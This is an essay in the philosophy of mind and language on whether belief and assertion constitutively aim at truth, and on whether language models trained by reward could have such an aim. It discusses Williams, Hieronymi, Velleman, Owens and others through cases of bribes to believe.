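# Whether Assertion Has a Constitutive Aim of Truth, and Whether Artificial Systems Can Have One

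## What it means for belief or assertion to aim at truth

Many philosophers hold that belief and assertion aim at truth. Assertion is the speech act of presenting a proposition as true, as people do when they state or claim something. To say that belief and assertion aim at truth means that a mental state or an utterance must stand in a special relation to truth to count as a belief or an assertion. Some philosophers take this relation to be an intention, others a norm, and others a function. Their dispute now bears on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because developers train them partly by rewarding answers that people or answer keys mark as good.

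Falsity is a defect in a belief or an assertion, but not in a supposition. Ana believes that the last train leaves at eleven, when it leaves at ten. Something is wrong with her belief, even if she read an outdated timetable in good faith and never takes the train. Ben, who is planning an evening out, supposes for the sake of argument that the last train leaves at eleven, and works out whether he would have time for dinner. His supposition is not at fault for being false, and he may know that it is false. Carla tells a stranger on the platform that the last train leaves at eleven. Her statement has the same defect as Ana's belief, and the stranger can object to it simply because it was false.

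Desires resemble Ben's supposition here. Fileva observes in *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* that a false belief seems defective because it is false, while an unsatisfied desire does not seem defective because it is unsatisfied. Knowledge is at the other extreme, since nobody can know a falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* places belief between the two, tied to truth more closely than imagining but more loosely than knowing. The word "aim" seems apt because a false belief is still a belief, and an aim is something an act or state can fail to reach. Philosophers also use the more neutral word "truth-directedness", which leaves open how belief is related to truth.

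### Two sources of the idea

The best-known source for the idea that assertion aims at truth is a comparison the British philosopher Michael Dummett drew in his 1959 article "Truth". Someone could learn how the chess pieces move and how to sort final positions into wins, losses and draws without ever hearing that players try to win. That person would lack part of the concept of winning, and sorting more positions would not supply it. Dummett thought that an account of truth has the same gap if it only sorts sentences into true and false, because it leaves out that people who make statements aim to make true ones. This omission matters because if two players kept all the moves and final positions of chess but each tried to be checkmated, they would be playing a different game.

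The philosopher of language Neri Marsili argues that assertion can aim at truth even though liars try to say something false, because the aim of a practice is separate from the aims of the people who take part in it. *Truth and assertion* gives the example of a chess player who only wants to bore an opponent and plays for a stalemate. The player succeeds by a personal standard but falls short by the standard of chess. Similarly, a liar can achieve their own aim while falling short of the aim of assertion. In *Truth* (2021), Marsili develops the point by saying that everyone who asserts something purports to be trying to say something true, whether or not they really are.

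For belief, the phrase comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams's *Deciding to believe* (1973) sets aside religious and moral conviction and deals with plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining or that the substance on the table is salt. Under the heading "beliefs aim at truth" Williams gathered three features:

- People can assess beliefs as true or false, which they cannot do with many other psychological states.
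- To believe a proposition is to believe that it is true.
- To say "I believe that it is raining" is, in general, to claim in a qualified way that it is raining. This is why "I believe that it is raining, but it is not" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together.

A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), points out that the first two of these features are also true of supposing and imagining. Ben's supposition is false, and to suppose that the train leaves at eleven is to suppose that this is true. The third feature looks more like a consequence of truth-directedness than an account of it, and even the consequence needs explaining, because someone who says "she believes that it is raining" is not claiming that it is raining. The objection seems right, since Williams's list describes belief accurately but does not distinguish Ana's belief from Ben's supposition.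 Later writers have mostly used "aims at truth" for a single further feature that would.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Williams had also used the phrase for a different purpose in 1966, to distinguish fact-stating talk ("the moon is about 384,000 km from the Earth") from evaluative talk ("Bardot is good"). That distinction concerns which subjects have facts for a statement to get right, a question that arises mainly in ethics.

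### What "constitutive" means

Most defenders of the slogan add that the aim is constitutive. A feature is constitutive of a kind if it is part of what makes something a member of that kind, so that nothing without it would be a member. Philosophers have proposed two models of how an aim could be constitutive, and the two have different implications.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, who takes the aim of belief to be a goal of the believer, compares believing with hiding an object. Someone who puts a letter in a drawer conceals it only if their goal is that someone else not find it. Tidying the desk could involve exactly the same movements. The goal makes the act one of concealing, even if the other person opens the drawer a minute later.

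The other model is chess, which Ralph Wedgwood uses to defend the view that truth is a norm for belief. Pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as a chess move only because the rules of chess apply to it, so that others can call it legal or illegal. The player's private goals are irrelevant. On this model, a state is a belief only if people can assess it by a standard of truth, which must apply however often believers violate it. Dummett also used chess, but his comparison was about the point of playing, while Wedgwood's is about the rules. These differ because the rules allow moves that don't bring checkmate closer.

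One argument that truth-directedness is constitutive of belief, in either way, starts from the difference between Ana and Ben. If only truth-directedness distinguishes believing from supposing and imagining, then a state without it is not a belief, so every belief must have it. The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that nothing else sets belief apart from those states. Critics surveyed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguish belief by other means, for instance by the way beliefs combine with desires to move people to act.

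The claim that belief aims at truth can also concern either the concept of belief or its nature. It is part of the concept of a bachelor that bachelors are unmarried, and anyone who understands the word thinks of them that way. Water is H2O by nature, but people had the concept of water for millennia before anyone knew its composition. Aiming at truth might be something that anyone who understands "belief" has to grasp, or it might be essential to belief but open to discovery, as the composition of water was. Philosophers usually hold that the claim about nature does not entail the claim about the concept, and several deny the reverse entailment as well. If the conceptual claim is true, people who call a state of a computer program a belief are committed to saying that the state aims at truth. If the claim about nature is true, whether the program has beliefs depends on what its states are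 like, whatever people call them.

### Three readings, and two things they are not

On the first reading, the believer or speaker intends to get at the truth. Believing that the train leaves at eleven means accepting this with the aim of getting it right, much as hiding a letter means putting it away so that someone won't find it.

On the second reading, truth is a norm, a standard that determines what is correct, permitted or required and that still applies when people break it. A belief is correct if and only if it is true, and "aiming" at truth is a metaphor for being subject to that standard.

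On the third reading, truth-directedness is a function, meaning what something is supposed to do because of how selection, training or design shaped it. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a system for forming beliefs could have the function of forming true ones even if nobody intended it.

Goals and norms can be hard to tell apart because people criticise failures to meet either. Marsili distinguishes them by whether the failure is impermissible. A footballer who shoots a penalty wide is unsuccessful but breaks no rule, while one who deliberately handles the ball does something impermissible. Marsili then describes Francesca, who tells a friend that she has a meteorite at home, not knowing that thieves took it that afternoon. If truth is the goal of assertion, her statement failed but she did nothing impermissible. If truth is a rule of assertion, she broke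 the rule, though she has an excellent excuse. On either view, something is wrong with what she said.

All three readings differ from a claim about direction of fit, an idea Fileva traces to Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 work. Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man should change the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective should change the record. Desires resemble the list, and beliefs resemble the record. On many accounts, however, suppositions also resemble the record, since they too represent things as being a certain way, so direction of fit would not distinguish Ana from Ben. A philosopher can avoid this result by adding that a false record *should* be revised, a requirement that doesn't apply to Ben's supposition. But that requirement is a norm, and the norm would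 then explain the difference between Ana and Ben. It is better to treat direction of fit as something belief shares with other states, and truth-directedness as whatever sets belief apart, although some philosophers do identify the two.

The same problem arises for assertion. Marsili explains the aim of assertion by its direction of fit. By convention, statements have to match the world, so a statement succeeds only if it is true. Conjectures and hypotheses also have to match the world, so Marsili accepts that aiming at truth is necessary for assertion but does not define it.

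Truth-directedness is also different from the value of having true beliefs. True beliefs about trains help people get home, and some philosophers think that true belief is worth having for its own sake. But this value varies with people's interests, whereas a false belief is defective whatever their interests are. A belief about the number of tiles on a station roof may be worth nothing to anyone, but it is still mistaken if the number is wrong. People also value truth in things other than beliefs, such as guesses and hypotheses.

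Fileva rejects the slogan that belief aims at truth but accepts most of the observations behind it. On this view, evidence limits what a person may rationally believe without giving belief an aim. Similarly, people who go for a walk stay within the law, but it would be odd to say that they have two aims, to enjoy the weather and to do something legal. The analogy works well against the intention reading, since most people forming a belief about the weather have no purpose concerning truth in mind. It has less force against the norm reading, because the law does apply to the walker, and on that reading having an aim only requires being subject to a standard.

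### How a language model comes to say true things

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which training adjusts.

In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each position, the training program looks up the next token and adjusts the model's numbers to make that token slightly more probable. The program tries to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. If the document continues with "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the writer made the common mistake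 and put "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the adjustment makes the error more probable. The penalty is calculated the same way whether or not the text is true. A model with only this training, called a base model, will usually name the right capital because most writers do, and it will continue a conspiracy pamphlet in the same style.

After some training on sample answers, the model produces several replies to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model to predict them and score many more replies. An algorithm then adjusts the first model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Raters can mark down a falsehood they notice, and to that extent the scores favour truth, but a falsehood they find convincing scores as high as a true answer would.

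Developers also train models on checked answers. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a programming task with automatic tests, and a program scores each attempt. A persuasive manner does not raise the score. But the method works only for questions that have an answer key or a test, and if the program checks only the final answer, bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets full marks. Training on ratings and training on checked answers are both forms of reward training, which makes outputs with high scores more likely. In practice, developers mix and repeat them.

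If a model trained in this way answers most factual questions truly, whether it has an aim of the kind that philosophers attribute to belief and assertion depends on how "aim" is read. On the intention reading, the system must have truth as a goal. On the norm reading, a standard of truth must apply to it. On the function reading, training must have given it the job of saying what is true, as distinct from the job of earning high scores. The fact that rewards produced the model's tendency to say true things does not settle the question by itself, since children also learn to tell the truth partly through praise and correction, and neither does the model's reliability, since a good thermometer is reliable and asserts nothing.

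Williams considered a closely related question in 1973. As *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* reconstructs his argument, he imagined a machine whose states aim at truth in his sense and rest on evidence, and which expresses those states by asserting them. He was prepared to credit the machine with a rudimentary form of knowledge, but not with even a rudimentary form of belief, because it has no will and so cannot choose to assert something insincerely.

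## Why a reward seems the wrong kind of reason to believe

Suppose a billionaire offers Dev a million dollars to believe that the number of stars in the universe is even. Dev must hold the belief at noon tomorrow, when a reliable brain scan will check for it, so pretending won't work. He thinks the number is as likely to be odd as even. He could use the money, and the belief would harm nobody. Even so, it seems he can't simply decide to believe it, as he could decide to raise his arm if the billionaire paid him to do that instead.

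Some similar offers are easier to accept. Jonathan Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), imagines threatening to kick someone on both shins unless they believe he can make threats. The victim believes it at once, but only because the threat is evidence that he can. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), describes someone who has a reason to believe that the lights are on in their office and only has to flip the switch. But the billionaire will pay Dev whether the number of stars is odd or even, so the offer is no evidence about the number, and Dev cannot make the number even and know that he has done so.

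The offer can still lead Dev to try to make himself believe that the number is even. He can hire a hypnotist, or spend the night reading only numerologists who favour even numbers. Pascal gave similar advice to people who accepted his argument that belief in God was the better bet but could not believe. He told them to take holy water, have masses said and act like believers until belief followed. Bennett calls this kind of inducement mediated, because it gets people to do something that then produces the belief. An immediate inducement would have Dev believe "just like that". The money could immediately induce him to say that the number is even, or to suppose so for an hour.

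Descartes and Newman seem to have thought that people can believe voluntarily, but Bennett suspects that they meant an inner act of assent. Dev could inwardly assent to the claim that the number is even and still think it no more than 50% likely, in which case he would fail the scan.

### Williams's argument and the people of Credam

Williams held that what stops Dev is not a quirk of human psychology. Most people cannot blush at will, but perhaps someone could, whereas Williams thought that nobody could possibly believe at will. The main argument in *Deciding to believe* has these steps:

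1. Beliefs aim at truth, so to regard a state as one's own belief is to regard its content as true.
2. People who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire them whether they were true or not.
3. So nobody could, in full consciousness, regard a state as their own belief and also know that they had acquired it at will.
4. Anyone who can acquire beliefs at will must know that they can.
5. Nobody could know this if, after every success, they had to believe that it had not taken place.
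6. So nobody can acquire beliefs at will.

If Dev remembers at noon that he settled on "even" for the money, without regard to the stars, he can hardly go on thinking that the number is even. To keep the belief, he would have to forget how he came by it. But if he forgot every time, Williams thought, he could never find out that he had the ability to form beliefs this way.

Bennett's reply challenges the fifth step. He imagines a community, Credam, whose members occasionally think it would be good to believe something they don't believe, and will themselves to believe it. A Credamite who does this then finds the proposition more probable and forgets having willed the belief. If a friend later tells him what he did, he may reject the story or accept it. If he accepts it, he usually loses the belief and remembers willing it. Credamites therefore know that they sometimes believe at will, although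 none of them can ever remember willing a belief they still hold.

Even in Credam, Dev would struggle to make himself believe that the number of stars is even. Bennett stipulates that Credamites can only will themselves to believe things for which they already see some evidence, and Dev has no evidence that favours even numbers over odd ones. He might also infer from the million dollars in his bank account that he had been paid to form the belief. But if a Credamite had heard an astronomer's hunch that the number was even, and had another explanation for the money, Williams's argument would not rule out his forming the belief and collecting the reward.

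Bennett's second objection seems to me more damaging. Williams's argument does not depend on the belief's arriving "just like that". Someone who remembers paying a hypnotist to give them a belief would find it as hard to keep as someone who remembers willing it, yet Williams accepted that hypnosis can produce beliefs. Williams also argued that beliefs about the world must be regularly connected with what people perceive, and that states produced at will would lack this connection. Bennett replied that beliefs need only usually arise from perception, which leaves room for exceptions, and that this argument would also rule out beliefs produced by hypnosis.

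According to Buckareff, the argument in *Deciding to believe* is widely regarded as a failure. Bennett thought Williams had not shown Credam to be impossible, but he still shared Williams's conclusion. He did not think Credam was really possible, and he tried to find a better explanation. He proposed that beliefs are dispositions, and that nothing can gain a disposition without changing in some other respect, as a metal becomes brittle through a change in its structure. People would therefore always have to do something else to acquire a belief. Five friends independently pointed out that an arm cannot go up without going up in some particular way, so by the same reasoning nobody could simply raise an arm. Bennett published his paper as an account of a failure.

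### Transparency and wishful thinking

In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Nishi Shah (2006) uses Richard Moran's term "transparency" for a feature of deliberation. When people ask themselves whether to believe something, they inevitably end up asking whether it is true, because the answer to the second question determines the answer to the first. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing looks out of the window. If Dev wonders whether to believe that the number of stars is even, he finds himself wondering whether it is even, and the million dollars has no bearing on that. If the billionaire had instead paid him to imagine an even number of stars, Dev would not have needed to find out anything about astronomy.

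The shift from one question to the other does not seem to involve any reasoning. If truth were just one of Dev's goals in deliberating, he could discover that the number of stars was even and still need a further premise, that it is good to believe the truth about the stars, before deciding to believe it. Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, denies that there is any such gap. This seems right, because once Dev is convinced that the number is even, he has nothing left to decide.

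A Harvard course handout, *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), notes an ambiguity in how Shah describes transparency. In some places he says that the same considerations always settle both questions, and in others that they must. If "must" expresses an obligation, people could presumably violate it, and then the same considerations would not always settle both. The descriptive claim is enough for Dev's case, because he can't treat the money as settling whether to believe.

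Transparency concerns what people can openly treat as relevant when they deliberate, so it is compatible with wishful thinking. Suppose Dev reads numerology all night, and by morning an argument he would have laughed at the day before seems rather good to him. The money has affected what he believes, but he has not reasoned from it. If he noticed its influence, he would have grounds to distrust the argument. Shah accepts that practical considerations often influence belief in this way, provided the believer doesn't acknowledge them.

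People can even cultivate a comforting belief deliberately. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* describes a seriously ill person who becomes convinced that she will recover by picturing herself healthy in the future, without learning anything new about her illness. Fileva offers this as an example of a belief that does not aim at truth. But the example is compatible with transparency, because the exercise works, if it does, by making recovery seem likely. The patient does not treat the comfort of the belief as evidence that she will recover.

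### Believing as settling a question

Hieronymi's explanation of why the bribe fails starts from a common philosophical definition of a reason, as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. By that definition, she argues in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), the prospect of a reward is as good a reason to believe something as the prospect of learning something is to attend a lecture. Objecting that money cannot make a belief rational or justified doesn't solve the problem, because in one sense Dev would be quite rational to believe that the number is even. We would still have to explain why that is the wrong sense.

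Hieronymi proposes instead that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. In Dev's predicament, one question is whether the number of stars is even, and another is whether it would be good to believe that it is. To settle the first question for oneself with a yes is to believe that the number is even. Hieronymi calls the considerations that someone takes to bear on that question "constitutive reasons" for the belief. Any other considerations in its favour are "extrinsic reasons".

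The million dollars is an extrinsic reason, and Dev can find it completely convincing. He then believes it would be good to believe that the number is even, and he may intend to call a hypnotist. But he has not answered the question about the stars, and this is not weakness of will. Hieronymi compares demanding that he believe for such a reason to asking why someone can't subtract two by adding one.

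Constitutive reasons can be very bad ones. A numerologist who thinks that the universe prefers even numbers has a constitutive reason to believe that the number of stars is even, because she takes this preference to bear on how many there are. The distinction depends on which question people take a consideration to bear on, so one fact can supply reasons of both kinds. In an example from Hieronymi, someone has an exam on Wednesday, and today is Friday. This suggests that she will do well, since there is time to study. It also makes it useful to believe that she will, since worry would otherwise spoil her weekend. Fileva's patient may be in a similar position. If she thinks that confidence helps people to recover, the benefit of her belief is some evidence for it, whereas Dev's confidence has no effect on the number of stars.

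People can therefore control their beliefs in two ways. They exercise what Hieronymi calls evaluative control when they change their beliefs in the course of thinking about what is true, as a driver does when she learns that she must leave at rush hour and revises her estimate of the journey. They exercise managerial control when they act on their own minds from the outside, as they would move a coffee cup. Dev can respond to the money only through managerial control.

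Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, grants that Bennett's community of Credam may be possible but denies that its members believe at will. On this view, they make themselves believe, as someone might with the help of a hypnotist, but they can do it without one. If a cook could produce soup merely by deciding to, the soup would still be the product of the action and not something the cook does. Belief is a product too. Suppose a Credamite decides to believe that the number of stars is even, and his power fails him. People could ask why he thought the belief worth having, but they could not ask why he thinks the number is even, since he doesn't think so yet. Ordinary actions are different, because someone who has decided to make soup already has to answer for dirtying a pot, even if the stove never lights.

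One reason to doubt that this explanation depends on an aim or norm of truth is that intentions resist bribes in the same way. Hieronymi cites a puzzle by Gregory Kavka in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the money arrives in the morning whether or not the person later drinks it. The payment makes the intention worth having but gives no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how anyone who understood the offer could form the intention. Intentions do not aim at truth, but according to Hieronymi, people form them, as they form beliefs, by settling a question, in this case whether to drink.

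The Credam example supports the same conclusion. J. David Velleman holds that belief aims at truth because something regulates it to track the truth. Hieronymi points out that neither this view nor Wedgwood's norm of truth would prevent a Credamite from willing himself into a state that is regulated for truth, or subject to a standard of truth, from then on.

The account does contain some norms, however. To distinguish believing from supposing, Hieronymi says that believers are answerable for their beliefs. Others can ask them what shows a belief to be true, and can criticise them if it conflicts with their other beliefs. These standards explain what it is to have settled a question in earnest. It then follows that a bribe fails as a reason to believe, without any further rule that people ought to believe only truths, or any further goal of believing them. Hieronymi accepts that belief aims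 at truth, but means only that believers are committed to the truth of what they believe.

### The case for practical reasons

Pragmatists hold that the benefits of a belief can be genuine reasons to have it, while evidentialists hold that only evidence can be. Stephanie Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, gives two examples that make pragmatism attractive. Believing in an afterlife would relieve someone of crippling anxiety about death, and believing that your son committed a violent crime would make you suffer. The relief naturally seems like a reason to believe, and the suffering like a reason not to. People weigh anxiety and suffering when they decide what to do, and pragmatists see no reason to ignore them in the case of belief.

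Against this, Shah argues that a consideration can be a reason for someone to do or believe something only if it could move them when they deliberate about it. Given transparency, the million dollars could not move Dev in this way, so it is not a reason for him to believe anything about the stars, although it is a reason to see the hypnotist. The pragmatist Richard Foley accepts that offering people a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat will not persuade them, but he treats this as a limitation of human psychology. On this view, Dev has an excellent reason to believe but is unable to act on it.

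Shah replies that pragmatists must then explain transparency, and he rejects two explanations they might give. The first is that people want their beliefs to be true. But a husband may care more about his marriage than about whether his wife is faithful, and when he asks himself whether to believe that she is, the only question he faces is still whether it is true. The second is that only evidence can cause human beliefs, which would make wishful thinking impossible. Shah's own explanation is that the concept of belief contains a norm of truth.

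*Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* offers another explanation, attributing the inability to how the mind monitors and controls its own states. On this account, people have less freedom over all states that commit them to something's being so, of which belief is only one. A pragmatist could accept this, since it traces the inability to a control system rather than to the nature of belief. The account would still have to explain why Dev seems to have nothing left to decide once he is convinced that the number is even.

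Susanna Rinard attacks the link between reasons and deliberation. Warm feet are a reason to wear wool socks, but thinking about warm feet does not immediately result in wearing the socks. It results in an intention, then in putting the socks on, and only then in wearing them. Rinard argues that if the money is no reason for Dev to believe because it has to work through a visit to the hypnotist, then warmth is no reason to wear socks. Evidentialists could reply that warmth is strictly a reason only for the intention, or only for putting the socks on, but Rinard argues that neither reply saves their case.

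*Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), also by Rinard, notes that earlier pragmatist replies assumed that people can believe things without any evidence, which evidentialists may deny. Rinard's argument from indirect action does not need this assumption. People have to do many other things before they can write a book, but when they write one for pleasure, the pleasure is still their reason for writing it. Similarly, if Dev gets himself to believe by reading the numerologists' arguments, and does so for the money, a pragmatist can grant that the arguments helped convince him and still say that he believes for the money.

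These arguments and the soup example show that the number of steps between a reason and its result does not matter, and Hieronymi agrees. But socks and beliefs differ in another way. If someone asks Dev at lunch why he is wearing wool socks, "because they keep my feet warm" is a complete answer. If someone asks why he thinks the number of stars is even, "because I was paid a million dollars" explains how he came to think so, but also suggests that he isn't entitled to think it. By contrast, an author who admits to writing for pleasure doesn't undermine the book. I think this asymmetry remains despite Rinard's examples, although it does not prove that the money is no reason at all. Pragmatists can say that Dev's answer gives a reason for being in the state of believing, and that only custom leads people to expect evidence when they ask why somebody thinks something.

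According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Miriam McCormick's book *Believing Against the Evidence* argues that belief does not need an ethics of its own. People hold one another responsible for their views much as they do for their actions, which suggests that they have some control over both. On this view, evidence matters because true beliefs are useful. That would explain why pragmatists seldom recommend ignoring the evidence, and Rinard too thinks that following it is usually in people's interest. One of McCormick's respondents in the symposium defends transparency against the book. The stars case is also a difficulty for the view, because Dev can go only on the evidence when he asks himself whether to believe that the number of stars is even, although the truth is of no use to him and a false belief would make him rich. A follower of McCormick could answer that the habit of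 consulting evidence is so useful in general that people cannot drop it for a single bet.

Another challenge comes from philosophers who think that belief at will is sometimes possible. Blake Roeber's *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* draws on the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude reasonable, and argues that in some such cases none of the usual objections rules out believing at will. A juror, for example, might have evidence strong enough to permit believing that the defendant is guilty but not strong enough to require it. Even if Roeber is right about the juror, Dev's evidence is weaker, since a chance of one half no more permits him to believe that the number is even than it would permit him to believe that a tossed coin will land heads.

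### Three facts to explain

Although pragmatists and evidentialists disagree about what counts as a reason, most of them accept that Dev could go to a hypnotist to get the money but could not use the money as a premise for concluding that the number is even. An account of truth-directedness has to explain this. People's general desire for true beliefs isn't enough to explain it, because Dev may want the money more.

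The account must also leave room for wishful thinking. If a state had to respond to evidence alone to be a belief, the bribe could not produce one, but neither could Dev's night with the numerologists. Yet in the morning he has what looks like a belief. He would bet on it, argue for it, and be surprised to learn that the number was odd.

The remaining fact is that Dev can be wrong even after his belief has earned him the money. Suppose that the hypnosis works, he passes the scan, and the number of stars is odd. The belief has done everything he wanted from it, and nobody has been harmed, but he is still wrong about the stars. For Hieronymi, this is because he has given a false answer to a question. That is true, but it leaves open whether a false answer falls short of a goal, violates a norm or results from a system's failure to do its job.

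## Truth as the believer's intention or goal

Dev's belief about the stars earned him a million dollars but was still wrong. One explanation is that every belief has its own goal, truth, and that his belief did not achieve it. J. David Velleman developed this explanation in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000). A Harvard course handout, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), defines believing a proposition as accepting it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true.

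Velleman uses "acceptance" to mean regarding something as true, for whatever purpose. Ana believes that the last train leaves at eleven, and Ben supposes that it does to see whether he would have time for dinner. Both accept the proposition, but someone who merely wants the train to leave at eleven does not. Ana aims to accept the proposition only if it is true, so her acceptance fails if the train leaves at ten. Ben's acceptance does not fail in that case, because a false proposition can serve his purpose as well as a true one.

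The definition would be circular if "regarding as true" meant believing to be true, so Velleman explains it through action. To accept a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires or wishes if it were true. Velleman argues that imagining disposes people to act in this way, as belief does. A child who is pretending to be an elephant and wants a drink stretches her arms like a trunk towards a chair that stands in for a pail of water. A man hanging high above the ground in a metal cage clings to the bars because he imagines falling, although he knows the cage is secure. If imagining can move people to act as belief does, then what distinguishes belief must be what controls whether people go on accepting the proposition.

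Sometimes a person's intention guides what she comes to believe, as when Ana compares two timetables to find out when her train leaves. But people form most beliefs automatically. When rain hits the window, Ana believes it is raining before she has formed any intention about the weather. Velleman therefore allows the aim of truth to belong to a cognitive system that natural selection or training has designed to make her accept only truths.

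If belief aimed at whatever benefits the believer, a belief that earned Dev a million dollars would wrongly count as a complete success, even if it were false. Velleman also rejects the more demanding goal of knowledge, because an unjustified true belief is still correct.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen's 2006 account is stricter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines believing, in the primary sense, as accepting a proposition with the purpose of getting its truth-value right, and he holds that only an intention can literally supply a purpose. Ana's belief about the rain counts as a belief in a derivative sense. Nobody intended it, but the process that produced it would, to some degree, serve someone who intended to find out whether it was raining.

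Visual appearances would serve that person too, but they are not beliefs. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. The Harvard handout reports a similar objection to Velleman from a philosopher named Rosen, since natural selection has presumably designed vision to show things mostly as they are. A defender can reply that appearances do not involve acceptance. This reply seems right about the stick, because the viewer is not disposed to act as if it were bent, but it depends heavily on the notion of acceptance.

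### How a goal would make the bribe fail

Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, relies on the general principle that nobody can do something with a certain aim while aware that doing it will not further that aim. Suppose a man says that he rolls over in bed twice every morning to improve his health, and adds that he knows it won't help. We would doubt either that health is his aim or that he thinks the rolling is useless.

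Anyone trying to decide whether the number of stars is even is, trivially, trying to get the answer right. Dev knows that the million dollars has no bearing on how many stars there are. If he settled on "even" because of the money, he would be doing something he knew could not help him get the answer right, so he would not be trying to decide the question.

Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, uses a comparison to show why a larger bribe would not help. If someone offers a player a million dollars to shoot at the goal by deliberately throwing the ball into the stands, the player can throw it there, but that would not be shooting at the goal. Similarly, on Velleman's account, whatever Dev did directly for the money would not be believing.

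This explanation leaves room for wishful thinking, because people can pursue an aim badly without noticing. If the prospect of the money makes the numerologists' arguments look better to Dev than they are, he may still be trying to get the number right, just as a biased referee may be trying to make fair decisions. The explanation also accounts for the hypnotist, because Dev hires the hypnotist to get the money, and hypnosis furthers that aim.

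### Owens's comparison with guessing

Owens thinks this kind of explanation works for guesses, and bases an objection on that. On Owens's definition, guessing aims at the truth because whoever guesses something does so with the purpose of guessing it only if it is true. People therefore cannot make some guesses just because they are paid to. A person of ordinary height who is offered a million dollars to guess that she is exactly seven feet tall can say the words, but she cannot make the guess, because saying them would not be an attempt to get her height right.

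Yet guessers can take a prize into account in ways that believers cannot. Owens imagines a quiz master who asks whether the world's population is greater than 7 billion (the paper dates from 2003), with a million dollars for the right answer. A contestant who has no idea should guess, because a guess with an even chance of being right is worth half a million dollars on average and silence is worth nothing. But it would be unreasonable for the contestant to believe that the population is above 7 billion, however large the prize. If guessing and believing both have truth as their purpose, that purpose does not explain why belief requires so much more evidence.

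The objection applies to the example of the stars. Suppose the billionaire pays Dev to guess that the number of stars is even. Dev has no evidence either way, so "even" is as good an attempt at the truth as "odd", and it seems he can guess "even" because of the money, although he can't believe it for that reason. So if belief aimed at truth in the way guessing does, that aim would not stop a bribe to believe from working.

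Owens rejects several explanations of the difference. If believers, unlike guessers, cared only about avoiding error, they would do best to believe nothing. Believers might instead care more about truth than guessers do. But no sane person wants to avoid a false belief about the world's population more than they want a 50% chance of a million dollars, and a reasonable person in the contestant's position still withholds belief. A defender could also count only intellectual goals, such as avoiding error and having views on many subjects. Owens replies that it would then be a mystery why people should follow rules of evidence that ignore most of what matters to them. Saying that belief aims at knowledge while guessing aims only at truth does not help either, because knowledge requires enough evidence, and aiming at knowledge does not settle how much is enough.

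Guessers can also choose when to guess. In a timed quiz, a contestant can decide that two clues are enough and move on to the next question. A stamp collector can decide that he has checked a Penny Black for long enough and buy it. People weighing evidence can stop looking for more, but they can't get themselves to believe something by reflecting that the evidence is good enough for their purposes. Owens accepts that the importance of a subject affects how much evidence it is reasonable to require. But thinking about that importance does not move people to believe, though it does move them to guess.

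One reply is that a guess is an act while a belief is a state, and people generally have more direct control over their acts. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, mention this as one of several questions about guessing that they leave open. Their view of judgment suggests that the reply is not enough. They hold that judgment is a mental act of affirming a proposition and that it literally aims at truth. Dev can't judge that the number is even just to win money, any more than he can believe it for that reason. Guessing and judging, two acts with the same aim, would therefore still respond differently to a prize.

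Steglich-Petersen (2017), in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, replies that people do weigh the aim of truth against other aims, but they do so earlier, when deciding whether to take up a question. A teacher who wonders which pupil broke a window may decide not to find out, because she would then have to scold the culprit. Once she takes up the question, only evidence counts, because her aim is to believe that a given pupil did it if and only if that pupil did. If the prospect of scolding becomes too unpleasant, she can still abandon the question. Similarly, someone who has decided to visit a restaurant if and only if it got good reviews needs to look only at the reviews.

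Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2017), in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims*, answer that deciding whether to adopt an aim is not yet pursuing it. They also point out that people can make exceptions to their ordinary conditional aims. A woman who has resolved to run only if it is sunny can still run in the rain because she is training for a marathon. But a teacher who has concluded that the evidence does not show that a certain boy broke the window cannot make an exception and believe that he did.

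They seem to be right about the teacher. Owens had already distinguished inquiry, which people undertake for many reasons, from forming a belief once they have the evidence. He denied only that forming a belief has a purpose. Steglich-Petersen can insist that the teacher's original aim still guides her when she forms her belief. But that would be a strange aim, since she could freely weigh whether to adopt it but could make no exceptions to it afterwards.

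### Evidence about things nobody wants to know

Thomas Kelly's objection starts from the fact that a goal gives reasons only to people who have it. Most people don't care whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, but if they saw a film of him writing with his right hand, they would have a reason to believe that he was, and they would believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Kelly's argument notes that people sometimes prefer to have no belief on a matter. Suppose Ana is looking forward to a thriller and overhears a colleague say who the murderer is. She did not want a true belief about this, but it would be unreasonable of her to suspect someone else, and she probably couldn't.

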